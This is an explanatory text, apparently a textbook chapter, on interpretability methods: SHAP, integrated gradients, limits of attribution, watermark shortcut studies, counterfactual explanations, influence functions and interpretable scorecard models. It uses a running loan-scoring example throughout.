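The job gets its own 20 points plus half of the 30-point bonus for having both, and low debt gets its own 10 plus the other half. In general, if F is the set of all features and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have their actual values, feature i receives

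φᵢ = Σ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made this rule the basis of SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They listed three properties that attributions should have. *Local accuracy* means that the attributions and the baseline output add up to the model's actual output. *Missingness* means that a feature absent from the case gets an attribution of zero. *Consistency* means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall. They showed that among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values have all three properties.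 Game theorists usually start from a different list of four, which Popoola and Sheppard (2026) give in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. *Efficiency* is another name for local accuracy. *Symmetry* means that features with equal roles get equal attributions, *dummy* means that a feature that never makes a difference gets zero, and *additivity* means that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions.

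Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME produces Shapley values if its weights follow a particular formula instead of the user's choice of σ. In the two-feature example, the formula gives infinite weight to the baseline and to the actual case. The surrogate must therefore score them exactly 10 and 70, so its two coefficients must add up to 60. The other two applicants, with scores of 30 and 20, have equal weight. Under these conditions, the surrogate fits their scores best with coefficients of 35 and 25, which are the Shapley values.

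The number of sets S doubles with each added feature, so for large models SHAP software estimates the values from a sample of sets or with shortcuts for particular types of model.

### Integrated gradients: adding up small steps

For neural networks, the gradient is a measure of a feature's influence that takes less computation. It is the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes, but it only describes the model's behavior very close to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example of a network with one input whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1 instead of 0.

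Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to move in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and add up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

For the approved applicant and the baseline (0, 0), A and B both equal α along the line. The gradient for the job is 20 + 30α, which integrates to 35, and the gradient for low debt is 10 + 30α, which integrates to 25. In this case the results equal the Shapley values. In practice, Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

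They justified the method with axioms, because no experiment they could devise was able to separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test input. Integrated gradients have six properties:

- Sensitivity (a): if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- Sensitivity (b): a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
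- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. This covers the two small networks that calculate the lender's bonus with multipliers of 30 and 15.
- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sums of their attributions.
- Symmetry: interchangeable features with equal values get equal attributions.

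Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies all the axioms by following a single path from baseline to input. Shapley values also satisfy them, but they average over many paths and can give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two on a model that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the input that is 1, while the Shapley rule gives each input half. They call preferring one result "somewhat subjective", so the axioms narrow the choice of method but don't settle it.

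The straight line can also pass through inputs that cannot occur. Suppose the lender's formula ended in 30AB³ instead of 30AB. Every applicant would get the same score as before, since B is always 0 or 1. The Shapley values would stay at 35 and 25, but the integrated gradients would become 27.5 for the job and 32.5 for low debt, which reverses their order. The change comes entirely from how the formula scores values between 0 and 1, which no applicant can have.

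### Compared with what?

Both SHAP and integrated gradients depend on the baseline. For the refused applicant, who scores 30, the baseline (0, 0) gives her job +20 and her debt 0, while the baseline (1, 1) gives her job 0 and her debt −40. Both results are correct and complete, but they answer different contrastive questions. Her job explains why she scored 30 rather than 10, the score of someone with neither advantage, and her debt explains why she didn't score 70, like the people who got the loan. She presumably wants to know why she didn't score 70, so a lender that used (0, 0) would give her a true explanation that didn't answer her question.

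SHAP software often compares a case with a whole population instead of one baseline. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 32.5, and the refused applicant's job gets +13.75 and her debt gets −16.25. If nine in ten applicants at each debt level have stable jobs, the value for her job falls to +2.75, because her stable job then distinguishes her from few other applicants.

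Using a population also means deciding how to fill in an absent feature, since the model still needs a value for it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish a marginal approach, which draws values from the population regardless of what else is known about the applicant, from a conditional approach, which uses only people who match the applicant on the known features. Suppose everyone with high debt lives on the same street, nobody else does, and the model doesn't use addresses. The marginal approach gives the street zero. The conditional approach gives −7.5 to her debt and −7.5 to her street, because knowing the street is as good as knowing the debt. An applicant who read this might think moving house would help. The marginal approach avoids that mistake, but it runs the model on people who don't exist, such as residents of that street with low debt.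 Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally but proposed simplifying the calculation by treating the features as independent, which in practice gives the marginal version.

For images, a common baseline for integrated gradients is all black. The formula multiplies each gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black pixel always gets zero attribution, even if a black mark decided the classification. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues that in medicine the baseline should be a healthy version of the same patient's data, and proves that with a perfect healthy version, only the diseased parts get any attribution. That is a sensible contrast for a doctor, but whoever constructs the healthy version must already know a good deal about what the disease changes.

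The path from the baseline to the input also affects the attributions. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) moved a small bump in a model's output around a circle and explained the same distant point each time. The integrated gradients changed considerably whenever the bump crossed the line between the baseline and that point, although the model's behaviour near the point stayed the same.

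### What an attribution cannot tell you about nearby changes

People often use attributions to work out what would happen if a feature changed a little. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that any complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can fail entirely at this. A method is linear in their sense if, when a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

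Two hypothetical lenders both look at savings. The first adds 5 points for every thousand euros. The second adds 10 points per thousand up to three thousand, then subtracts 10 for every further thousand. An applicant with four thousand euros gets 20 points from either lender. Compared with a baseline of no savings, any complete method gives her savings +20 in both cases. If she saves another five hundred euros, her score rises by 2.5 points with the first lender and falls by 5 with the second, but she can't tell from the attribution which lender she is dealing with.

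The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that features vary continuously, that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple straight-line pieces outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can. Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any attribution, there is a model that has both.

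Now suppose a user tries to tell from the attribution whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Let specificity be the chance of recognising a rising model and sensitivity the chance of recognising a falling one, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves this limit, with one half for each, and so does always answering "rising", with 1 and 0. The same bound applies if the user wants to know whether the feature matters at all near this case. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. But a feature can have a value of zero and still matter. With the baseline (0, 0), the refused applicant's debt gets a value of exactly zero, yet paying it off would add 40 points.

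The theorem is about the least favourable model, so the methods may do better on the networks people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range. In almost all the tests, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance, both at identifying whether a feature mattered and at identifying which direction of change would raise the output. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images.

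All these methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. A user can also skip attribution and run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether ten pixels matter, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect, provided the output never changes faster than the input. Even then, complete and linear attributions can do no better than guessing.

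In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases, beyond what the prediction alone reveals. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative about shallow ones. Gradients become informative if the function's steepness and curvature are limited. They conclude that explanations of single decisions can be useful across all cases only if the model is already simple. An applicant would therefore need a guarantee about the model along with the attribution. However, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

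### Watermarks on cats and dogs

One of the best-known successes of attribution comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two image classifiers trained on the same public collection of photographs. The paper used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through a model and divides it among the inputs at each layer. For one classifier, an older type of model, the heatmap of a horse picture was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed. The classifier had learned a shortcut, a cue that works in the training data but has nothing to do with horses. People have since cited the case as proof that heatmaps reveal what a model has learned.

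Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested that inference with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a clue to the class. In the balanced version, half of each class had the watermark, so it didn't help identify the class. The third version had no watermarks. For each version, they trained networks on five splits of the data, with five random starting points per split.

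The networks trained on confounded pictures did use the watermark. They ranked a random dog and a random cat correctly 92% of the time when the test pictures were also confounded, but only 79% of the time when the test pictures were balanced. The networks trained on balanced pictures stayed at about 89% on every version of the test pictures.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to test pictures with and without the watermark: integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, two variants of LRP, and deconvolution, an older technique that also works backwards through the network. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, however the network had been trained. If attributions show what a network has learned,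 the ratio should have been much higher for the confounded networks. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (R²), depending on the method, while whether the network was the confounded or the balanced version explained 2% or 3%. When all three versions were compared, the version explained 8% to 31%, mainly because the watermark got even more importance in networks that had never seen one. A simple edge-detecting filter, which uses no network, produced similar maps.

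Part of this may be faithful. The networks trained without watermarks ranked 90% of pairs correctly on clean pictures but only 85% on confounded ones, so the watermark did affect their outputs, and an attribution method should reflect that. A balanced network might also use the watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal behind it. Clark and colleagues instead require importance to go to features that carry information about the class, which is a different standard from faithfulness. Their standard is right for someone looking for shortcuts, who needs to know whether the network treats the watermark as a sign of "dog", but the five methods could hardly show that.

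Another of their results is harder to excuse. They reversed the colour code, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright ones low numbers, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same and accuracy was similar. But for the SHAP variant and one of the LRP variants, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. The same happened with integrated gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. The formula for integrated gradients may explain why. With a baseline of all zeros, a pixel with a low number is close to the baseline and can get only a small score. In another experiment, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, brightening a picture increased the importance of lightness for every method except deconvolution, whether or not lightness had been a clue in training.

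These experiments used one common type of network and the methods' default settings. Clark and colleagues also discarded the sign of each score. Keeping it might have helped distinguish a watermark that consistently pushes the output towards "dog" from one that only disturbs the network.

Lapuschkin and colleagues established that the horse classifier did use the shortcut by editing its input pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's output for "horse" became much weaker. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag made almost no difference to a deep neural network whose heatmap showed the horse and rider. The heatmap was useful for choosing what to edit, but after Clark and colleagues' results, a bright watermark in a heatmap is weak evidence that the model uses it.

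Some later claims did rest on heatmaps. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) states that in an extreme case an explanation of a single test image can reveal this kind of misbehaviour. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports a similar experiment on the same collection of photographs with another deep network, and treats high importance on the watermark as confirming the shortcut. But Clark and colleagues found high importance on watermarks in networks that had no such shortcut, so confirming one also requires an intervention.

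There is also evidence on the other side. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps for a whole collection of pictures and found that their deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the pictures' edges, which was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. Plain blue has no sharp edges, so a bias towards eye-catching structure is less likely to explain these heatmaps, though the blue may have been bright.

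### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use these methods. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

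Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures, such as the share of the top features that two explanations have in common. They compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

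Some disagreements between methods disappear once it is clear what each one measures. For the refused applicant, a narrow LIME neighbourhood makes debt more important, while SHAP with the baseline (0, 0) assigns all the importance to the job, and neither is wrong. Sarpong and Commey trace many such conflicts to choices that users rarely see, including the baseline, the path and how an input's absence is defined, and propose a checklist for reporting them. Agreement between methods doesn't prove an explanation correct either, since all five of Clark and colleagues' methods highlighted the watermark in networks for which it was no clue.

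Even a single method can give conflicting results if the lender retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. In their lending example, income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated. Over 20 training runs that differ only in their random starting point, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. Each ranking may be faithful to its own model. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over 25 or more models and reporting ties. This describes well what the data support, but it may not describe the one model that refused the applicant.

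### The model and the world

An attribution describes how the model's output depends on its inputs, not what would happen if a person changed something in her life. Suppose the refused applicant sells her car to pay off her debts, and then loses her job because she can't get to work. Her debt had an attribution of −40 against the approved applicants, but her score falls from 30 to 20. The attribution didn't account for the job loss because the calculation held her job fixed while her debt changed.

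A feature can even have a large attribution without any connection to the outcome the model predicts. Suppose a credit bureau reports everyone's debts 5 points too high, and the lender's model has learned to add 5 points back for applicants who use that bureau. When one of these applicants is compared with a customer of another bureau, her bureau gets an attribution of +5, which is faithful to the model. But the choice of bureau has no bearing on who repays, and an applicant who switched to that bureau would gain nothing, because her reported debt would go up by the same 5 points. Clark and colleagues call features like this suppressors. Identifying the bureau as a suppressor requires knowing how it produces its figures, and that information is not in the model.

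## Changing the input and tracing the training data

Attribution methods divide a score among input features, but an applicant refused a loan may only want to know what would have got her approved. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that changes the decision. An engineer at the lender may instead want to know which past customers' records influenced how the model weighs debt. Training data attribution methods look for those training examples.

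### Searching for the smallest change

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that companies explain automated decisions by telling people what would have changed the outcome. For example, a lender that refused someone with an income of £30,000 could tell them that £45,000 would have been enough. The lender wouldn't have to reveal how its model works. EU case law has since taken up a similar idea.

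To find such a statement, one holds the model f fixed and searches for an altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the actual applicant, y′ is the score she would like, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The squared term penalises missing the desired score, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Wachter and colleagues repeatedly solve for x′ and increase λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

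For the refused applicant with a stable job and high debt (A = 1, B = 0), let y′ be 70, the score of an approved applicant, and let d be the number of features changed.

| Candidate (A, B) | Score | Changes | Total at λ = 0.0001 | Total at λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), unchanged | 30 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| (0, 0) | 10 | 1 | 1.36 | 4.6 |
| (0, 1) | 20 | 2 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| (1, 1) | 70 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

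When λ is very small, leaving her as she is has the lowest total. For any λ above 1/1600, low debt has the lowest total, so the method's explanation is that she would have scored 70 instead of 30 if her debt had been low.

Setting the target y′ at the lender's threshold of 50 would make the unchanged application the best solution at every λ, because 30 and 70 both miss 50 by 20 points and the formula penalises overshooting as much as falling short. If the software also allowed values of B between 0 and 1, it would hit 50 exactly with B = 0.5, a value no real applicant can have.

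### Choices that affect the answer

The distance measure can matter even more than the target. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then searched for the smallest change that would give each student an average predicted grade. When they measured distance as the sum of squared changes, the search turned a Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28 into a white student with a grade average of 5.3 and an exam score of 28.9. For another student, it returned a grade average of 8.4. Grade averages vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a change that is large for a grade average adds little to this distance.

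Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each feature's absolute change by its median absolute deviation, which measures how much the feature typically varies, and adding up the results. With this distance, the Black student's grade average stayed at 3.3 and the exam score rose to 33.5, but the student's race still changed to white. This distance tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation easier to read. But if nine in ten loan applicants have stable jobs, that feature's median absolute deviation is zero, and the formula divides by zero.

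The counterfactuals for both Black students in the published examples changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The white students' race stayed the same, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that race was irrelevant to their predictions. A counterfactual shows only some of the things a decision depends on. The refused applicant's counterfactual changes her debt and not her job, yet without the job, low debt would have brought her to only 20 points.

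Sometimes several equally small changes would each reverse the decision. Suppose the lender also offers a small loan with a threshold of 20. An applicant with neither a stable job nor low debt scores 10, and gaining either would get him the loan. Wachter and colleagues start their search from several random points and suggest giving people a varied set of the results. A lender that gives only one can choose the least awkward for itself.

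### Changes a person can make

Recourse is a person's ability to get a better decision by changing something about their situation. A counterfactual shows only that a different input would change the model's decision. It offers no recourse if it requires a different race or a younger age, so whoever runs the search has to decide which features may change. Even a feature that people can change may be linked to others, as debt was linked to the job for the applicant who sold her car.

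Wachter and colleagues do not model how a change in one feature affects the others. They defend this partly by arguing that accurate causal models are very hard to build and explain. They also point out that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes. This is a good defence when a lender has recorded an applicant's debt wrongly, since correcting the entry changes nothing else in her life. It is weaker when the lender presents the counterfactual as advice.

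Advice can also go out of date. By the time the applicant has paid off her debts, the lender may have raised its threshold or retrained its model. And a change that reverses the model's decision may not help her. If she moves her debts into her brother's name but keeps paying them, the model will approve her for a loan she may be unable to repay.

The same change can also be much harder for some people than for others. Popoola and Sheppard treat it as a form of unfairness when recourse is harder for one group than for another, even if the model approves both groups at the same rate.

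With photographs, the smallest change that changes the model's output is often too slight for a person to see. Researchers call such changes adversarial perturbations and find them with much the same calculation used to find counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the altered pictures lie slightly outside the range of real ones, and conclude that a counterfactual has to be possible as well as close to the original. People who study AI agents can avoid a numerical search by making a sensible edit to a transcript and rerunning the agent from there.

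### The influence of a training example

*Concept Influence* (2026) defines a training example's influence as how much a chosen behaviour changes when the example is given more or less weight. The behaviour has to be measured as a number, usually the model's loss on a test case, which is how badly the model predicts that case. Retraining the model without an example measures its influence directly, but this takes a separate training run for every example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They come from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017.

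Let ℓ(z, θ) be the loss on example z of a model with parameters θ. Suppose that training found the parameters θ* that minimise L, the average loss over n examples, so that the gradient of L at θ* is zero. If z now gets a little extra weight ε, the minimum moves by some amount Δ, to a point where the total gradient is again zero:

∇L(θ* + Δ) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ* + Δ) = 0.

For small changes, ∇L(θ* + Δ) is approximately HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. This gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ*). Removing z altogether corresponds to ε = −1/n. Multiplying the resulting Δ by the gradient at the test case z′ gives the estimated change in the test loss. The factor 1/n is the same for every example, and without it the influence of z on z′ is

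I(z, z′) = ∇ℓ(z′, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*).

If the result is positive, removing z should make the model worse at z′. The gradient at the training example z gives the strength and direction of that example's pull on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into movement. In directions where the average loss rises steeply, the other examples hold the parameters in place, so removing one example hardly moves them. The gradient at the test case z′ measures how much the movement changes the loss on z′.

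Suppose a lender predicts that every customer will make θ late payments, where θ is the average for its past customers. Four past customers made 2, 4, 6 and 12 late payments, so the fitted value θ* is 6. With the loss ½(θ − y)², the Hessian is 1 and the gradient at the customer with 12 late payments is −6. Removing this customer is therefore estimated to change the prediction by −6/4, to 4.5. Retraining on the other three gives 4. The estimated change is (n − 1)/n times the true change, a difference that hardly matters with a thousand customers.

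Neural networks pose more serious problems. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely train them to a minimum, and that H often has no inverse. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to replace H with a matrix that has no negative curvature and add a small constant to its diagonal. The inverse then exists, but the score no longer estimates exactly the effect of retraining without the example. Size is another obstacle. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the gradient at a single training example takes up 16 gigabytes, and H would have 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns. Practical methods such as EK-FAC and TRAK therefore rely on further approximations.

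### Comparing the estimates with retraining

Researchers often test these methods with the linear datamodeling score. They remove many random subsets of the training data, retrain the model each time, and measure its loss on a test case. They then predict each loss by adding up the method's influence estimates for individual examples. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured losses, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

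In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) came close to a score of 1. They fixed everything random about training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so that only the data could make a difference. They then calculated how the final loss depended on each example's weight by working back through every training step, without assuming that training had reached a minimum. When they removed a random 1% of the data used to fine-tune the language model Gemma-2B, their method scored 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than chance. Agreement declined when they removed more of the data. The calculation also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and has to be repeated for every test case.

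The method has not worked as well over long training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied it to small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over a full run of about 30,500 steps, the numbers grew so large that 45% of the scores were unusable. Limiting this growth fixed the problem, but the scores' agreement with retraining was then only 0.17 to 0.22. Over windows of 100 steps in a somewhat larger model, agreement was 0.86 to 0.99.

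Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, used a finer test: they removed one example from one training step and let training continue. The rank correlation between their estimates and the actual effects was 0.73 to 0.84 for GPT-2, an older language model, and 0.28 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B. It was higher when each training step changed the parameters less. With an earlier formula, which assumed a simpler training procedure than developers normally use, the correlation was 0.37 to 0.48 for GPT-2 and 0.16 to 0.33 for Llama.

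Someone who wants to remove harmful data cares mainly about the highest-ranked documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the documents that each method ranked highest for a set of factual questions, then retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 30% with EK-FAC's choices and by 8% with TRAK's. The standard loss produces almost no gradient for words that a model already predicts confidently, even if those words state the fact in question. With a different loss, the drop for TRAK rose to 40%. The drop for EK-FAC rose to 46% when they used that loss and counted only the ten highest-scoring words or word pieces in each document.

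For large models, the evidence is indirect. Retraining models with 1 to 32 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so Heo and colleagues checked how closely their compressed scores matched EK-FAC's. On GPT-2, which they could retrain, methods that agreed more with EK-FAC also predicted the results of retraining better. Agreement with EK-FAC is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing between ways of compressing gradients, but it doesn't show how accurate EK-FAC is for a model with 32 billion parameters.

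### What the top-ranked examples contain

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the expectation that the most influential training examples are the ones that state a fact or display a pattern. They trained pairs of small language models, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same collection without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For each test sentence that only the first model got right, they counted how many of the ten training sentences ranked most influential contained the removed pattern or fact.

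The best method reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for the choice between "himself" and "herself", where keyword search reached 100%. For facts, it reached at most 35%. Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts in Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris but not France.

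These sentences may have been influential, because a fact often has no single source. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that linked the two halves of each fact, along with many that mentioned only one half, accuracy on facts that Wikipedia supported fell only from about 20% to 17%.

Tracing is harder still when many documents state the same fact. Yu and colleagues taught a model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents each fact came from. When one document stated each fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With fifty documents per fact, it found less than 10%, and EK-FAC's success fell from 70% to 45%. Part of the problem is asking about the effect of each document separately. If fifty documents state a fact, removing any one may change nothing, although removing all fifty would erase the fact.

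### The case and its history

Counterfactuals and training data attribution can give a lender two different but true explanations of the same refusal. A counterfactual can show that the refusal depended on the applicant's debt, and attribution may show that the model counts debt heavily because many past borrowers with high debts failed to repay. The counterfactual would be the same if an engineer had written the formula by hand, so it can't help anyone find and correct bad training data. A list of past borrowers could help with that, as can reading a model's activations, but the list wouldn't tell the applicant what to change.

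Training also involves chance. Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish between how a particular model would have turned out with different data and how a newly trained model would turn out on average. When Lee and colleagues changed the random starting point or other training settings, the new ranking of individual blocks of text was almost uncorrelated with the old one (correlations of −0.01 to 0.09). A claim that one document caused a behaviour may therefore be true of one model but not of another trained on the same data.

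Larger groups gave more stable results. In every run, worked examples and simple sums were among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples from part of the training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of data at random. The worked examples were in the same format as the test, so the model may have failed to learn the arithmetic, or it may have failed to learn only how to set out an answer.

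People could also abuse the choice of method by picking whichever one supports the claim they want to make about the data, as *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns. A company in a dispute over whose work its model learned from would have an obvious motive to do this.

Even a perfect attribution would not explain why the training data contains the patterns it does. In the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as lower risk, a counterfactual would show that removing "asthma" from a patient's record raises the predicted risk. Training data attribution might identify the records of asthma patients who survived. Somebody would have to ask the doctors to learn that these patients survived because hospitals had treated them more aggressively.

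## Models built so that they can be read

LIME, counterfactuals and influence functions all start from a finished model that nobody designed to be understood. The alternative is to restrict the model before training, so that the finished model is its own explanation. The lender's four-parameter formula is one example. This approach can work very well for loan decisions, but it is still experimental and expensive for language models.

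### Rudin's argument

The best-known case for readable models is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019). Rudin argues that people should make decisions such as parole with models that are interpretable from the start. Her main premises are that explanations of black boxes are unreliable and that black boxes are usually unnecessary.

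The first premise rests partly on Rudin's claim that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere, since nobody would need the black box if an explanation matched it perfectly. Even an explanation that almost always agrees with the black box, she argues, may use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, with race as one of the features, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race and that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. The linear model can therefore give weight to race even if COMPAS never uses it.

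This premise is about surrogates, because by "explanation" Rudin means a second model that imitates the first. A counterfactual such as "With low debt, this applicant would have scored 70" can be exactly true of a black box without replacing it. Rudin separately objects that such counterfactuals don't help people combine a score with information the model lacks. For instance, COMPAS doesn't factor in the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who can't see the formula may not know that.

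For the second premise, Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful features. A program called CORELS used data from Broward County, Florida, to produce a model that predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

- the person is a man aged 18 to 20;
- the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the person has more than three prior offences.

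This model is about as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 items of information. If each item has an independent 1% chance of being entered wrongly, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain an error. But Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it, so this case is evidence against secrecy more than against complexity.

A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is closer to the lender's problem. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicts who will default, then explain it. A team that included Rudin entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She reports that the black boxes performed no better. She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version of her proposal would only require companies to report how accurate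 the interpretable alternatives are.

### Scorecards and additive models

The prize-winning model was additive. An additive model calculates

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …,

where each f can be any curve, so a reader needs only one graph per feature. The effect of one feature never depends on another, so there is no shared bonus to divide, as there was with Shapley values. The lender's formula is not additive, because the 30AB term depends on both features. A designer can add a term for a pair of features, but each such term gives the reader another table to study.

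A scorecard is simpler still, because it only adds up whole-number points. Rudin gives one that predicts arrest within three years of release. People gain points for prior arrests and for being 18 to 24, and lose one for being 40 or over. The risk is 1/(1 + e^(1 − score)). A 20-year-old with no prior arrests scores 1, a risk of 50%, and a 45-year-old with none scores −1, a risk of 11.9%.

A program called RiskSLIM chose the features and the points, though the result looks like something a person made up. It searches for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimise the prediction loss plus a penalty λ for every feature used. CORELS applies a similar penalty to rules, so with λ = 0.01, a further rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. These searches are much harder to compute than ordinary training, and Rudin accepts that many organisations lack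 staff who can do them. She thinks the effort is worthwhile when a flawed model could keep someone in prison.

### The Rashomon effect

It may seem lucky that such simple models are accurate. Rudin's explanation is the Rashomon effect, named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give coherent but incompatible accounts of the same event. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman used the name for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the set of all such models, the Rashomon set, which can be written as

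R = {f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(f*) + ε}.

Here F is the class of models being considered, f* is the best of them, and ε is the extra loss allowed. If the Rashomon set R is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) develops this idea into a formal theory, aiming to show that a simple, accurate model exists before anyone searches for it. *VAR* (2025) notes that noisy data lead to larger Rashomon sets, and data on loan repayment and crime are certainly noisy. The argument shows only that a simple model is likely to exist, and someone still has to find it.

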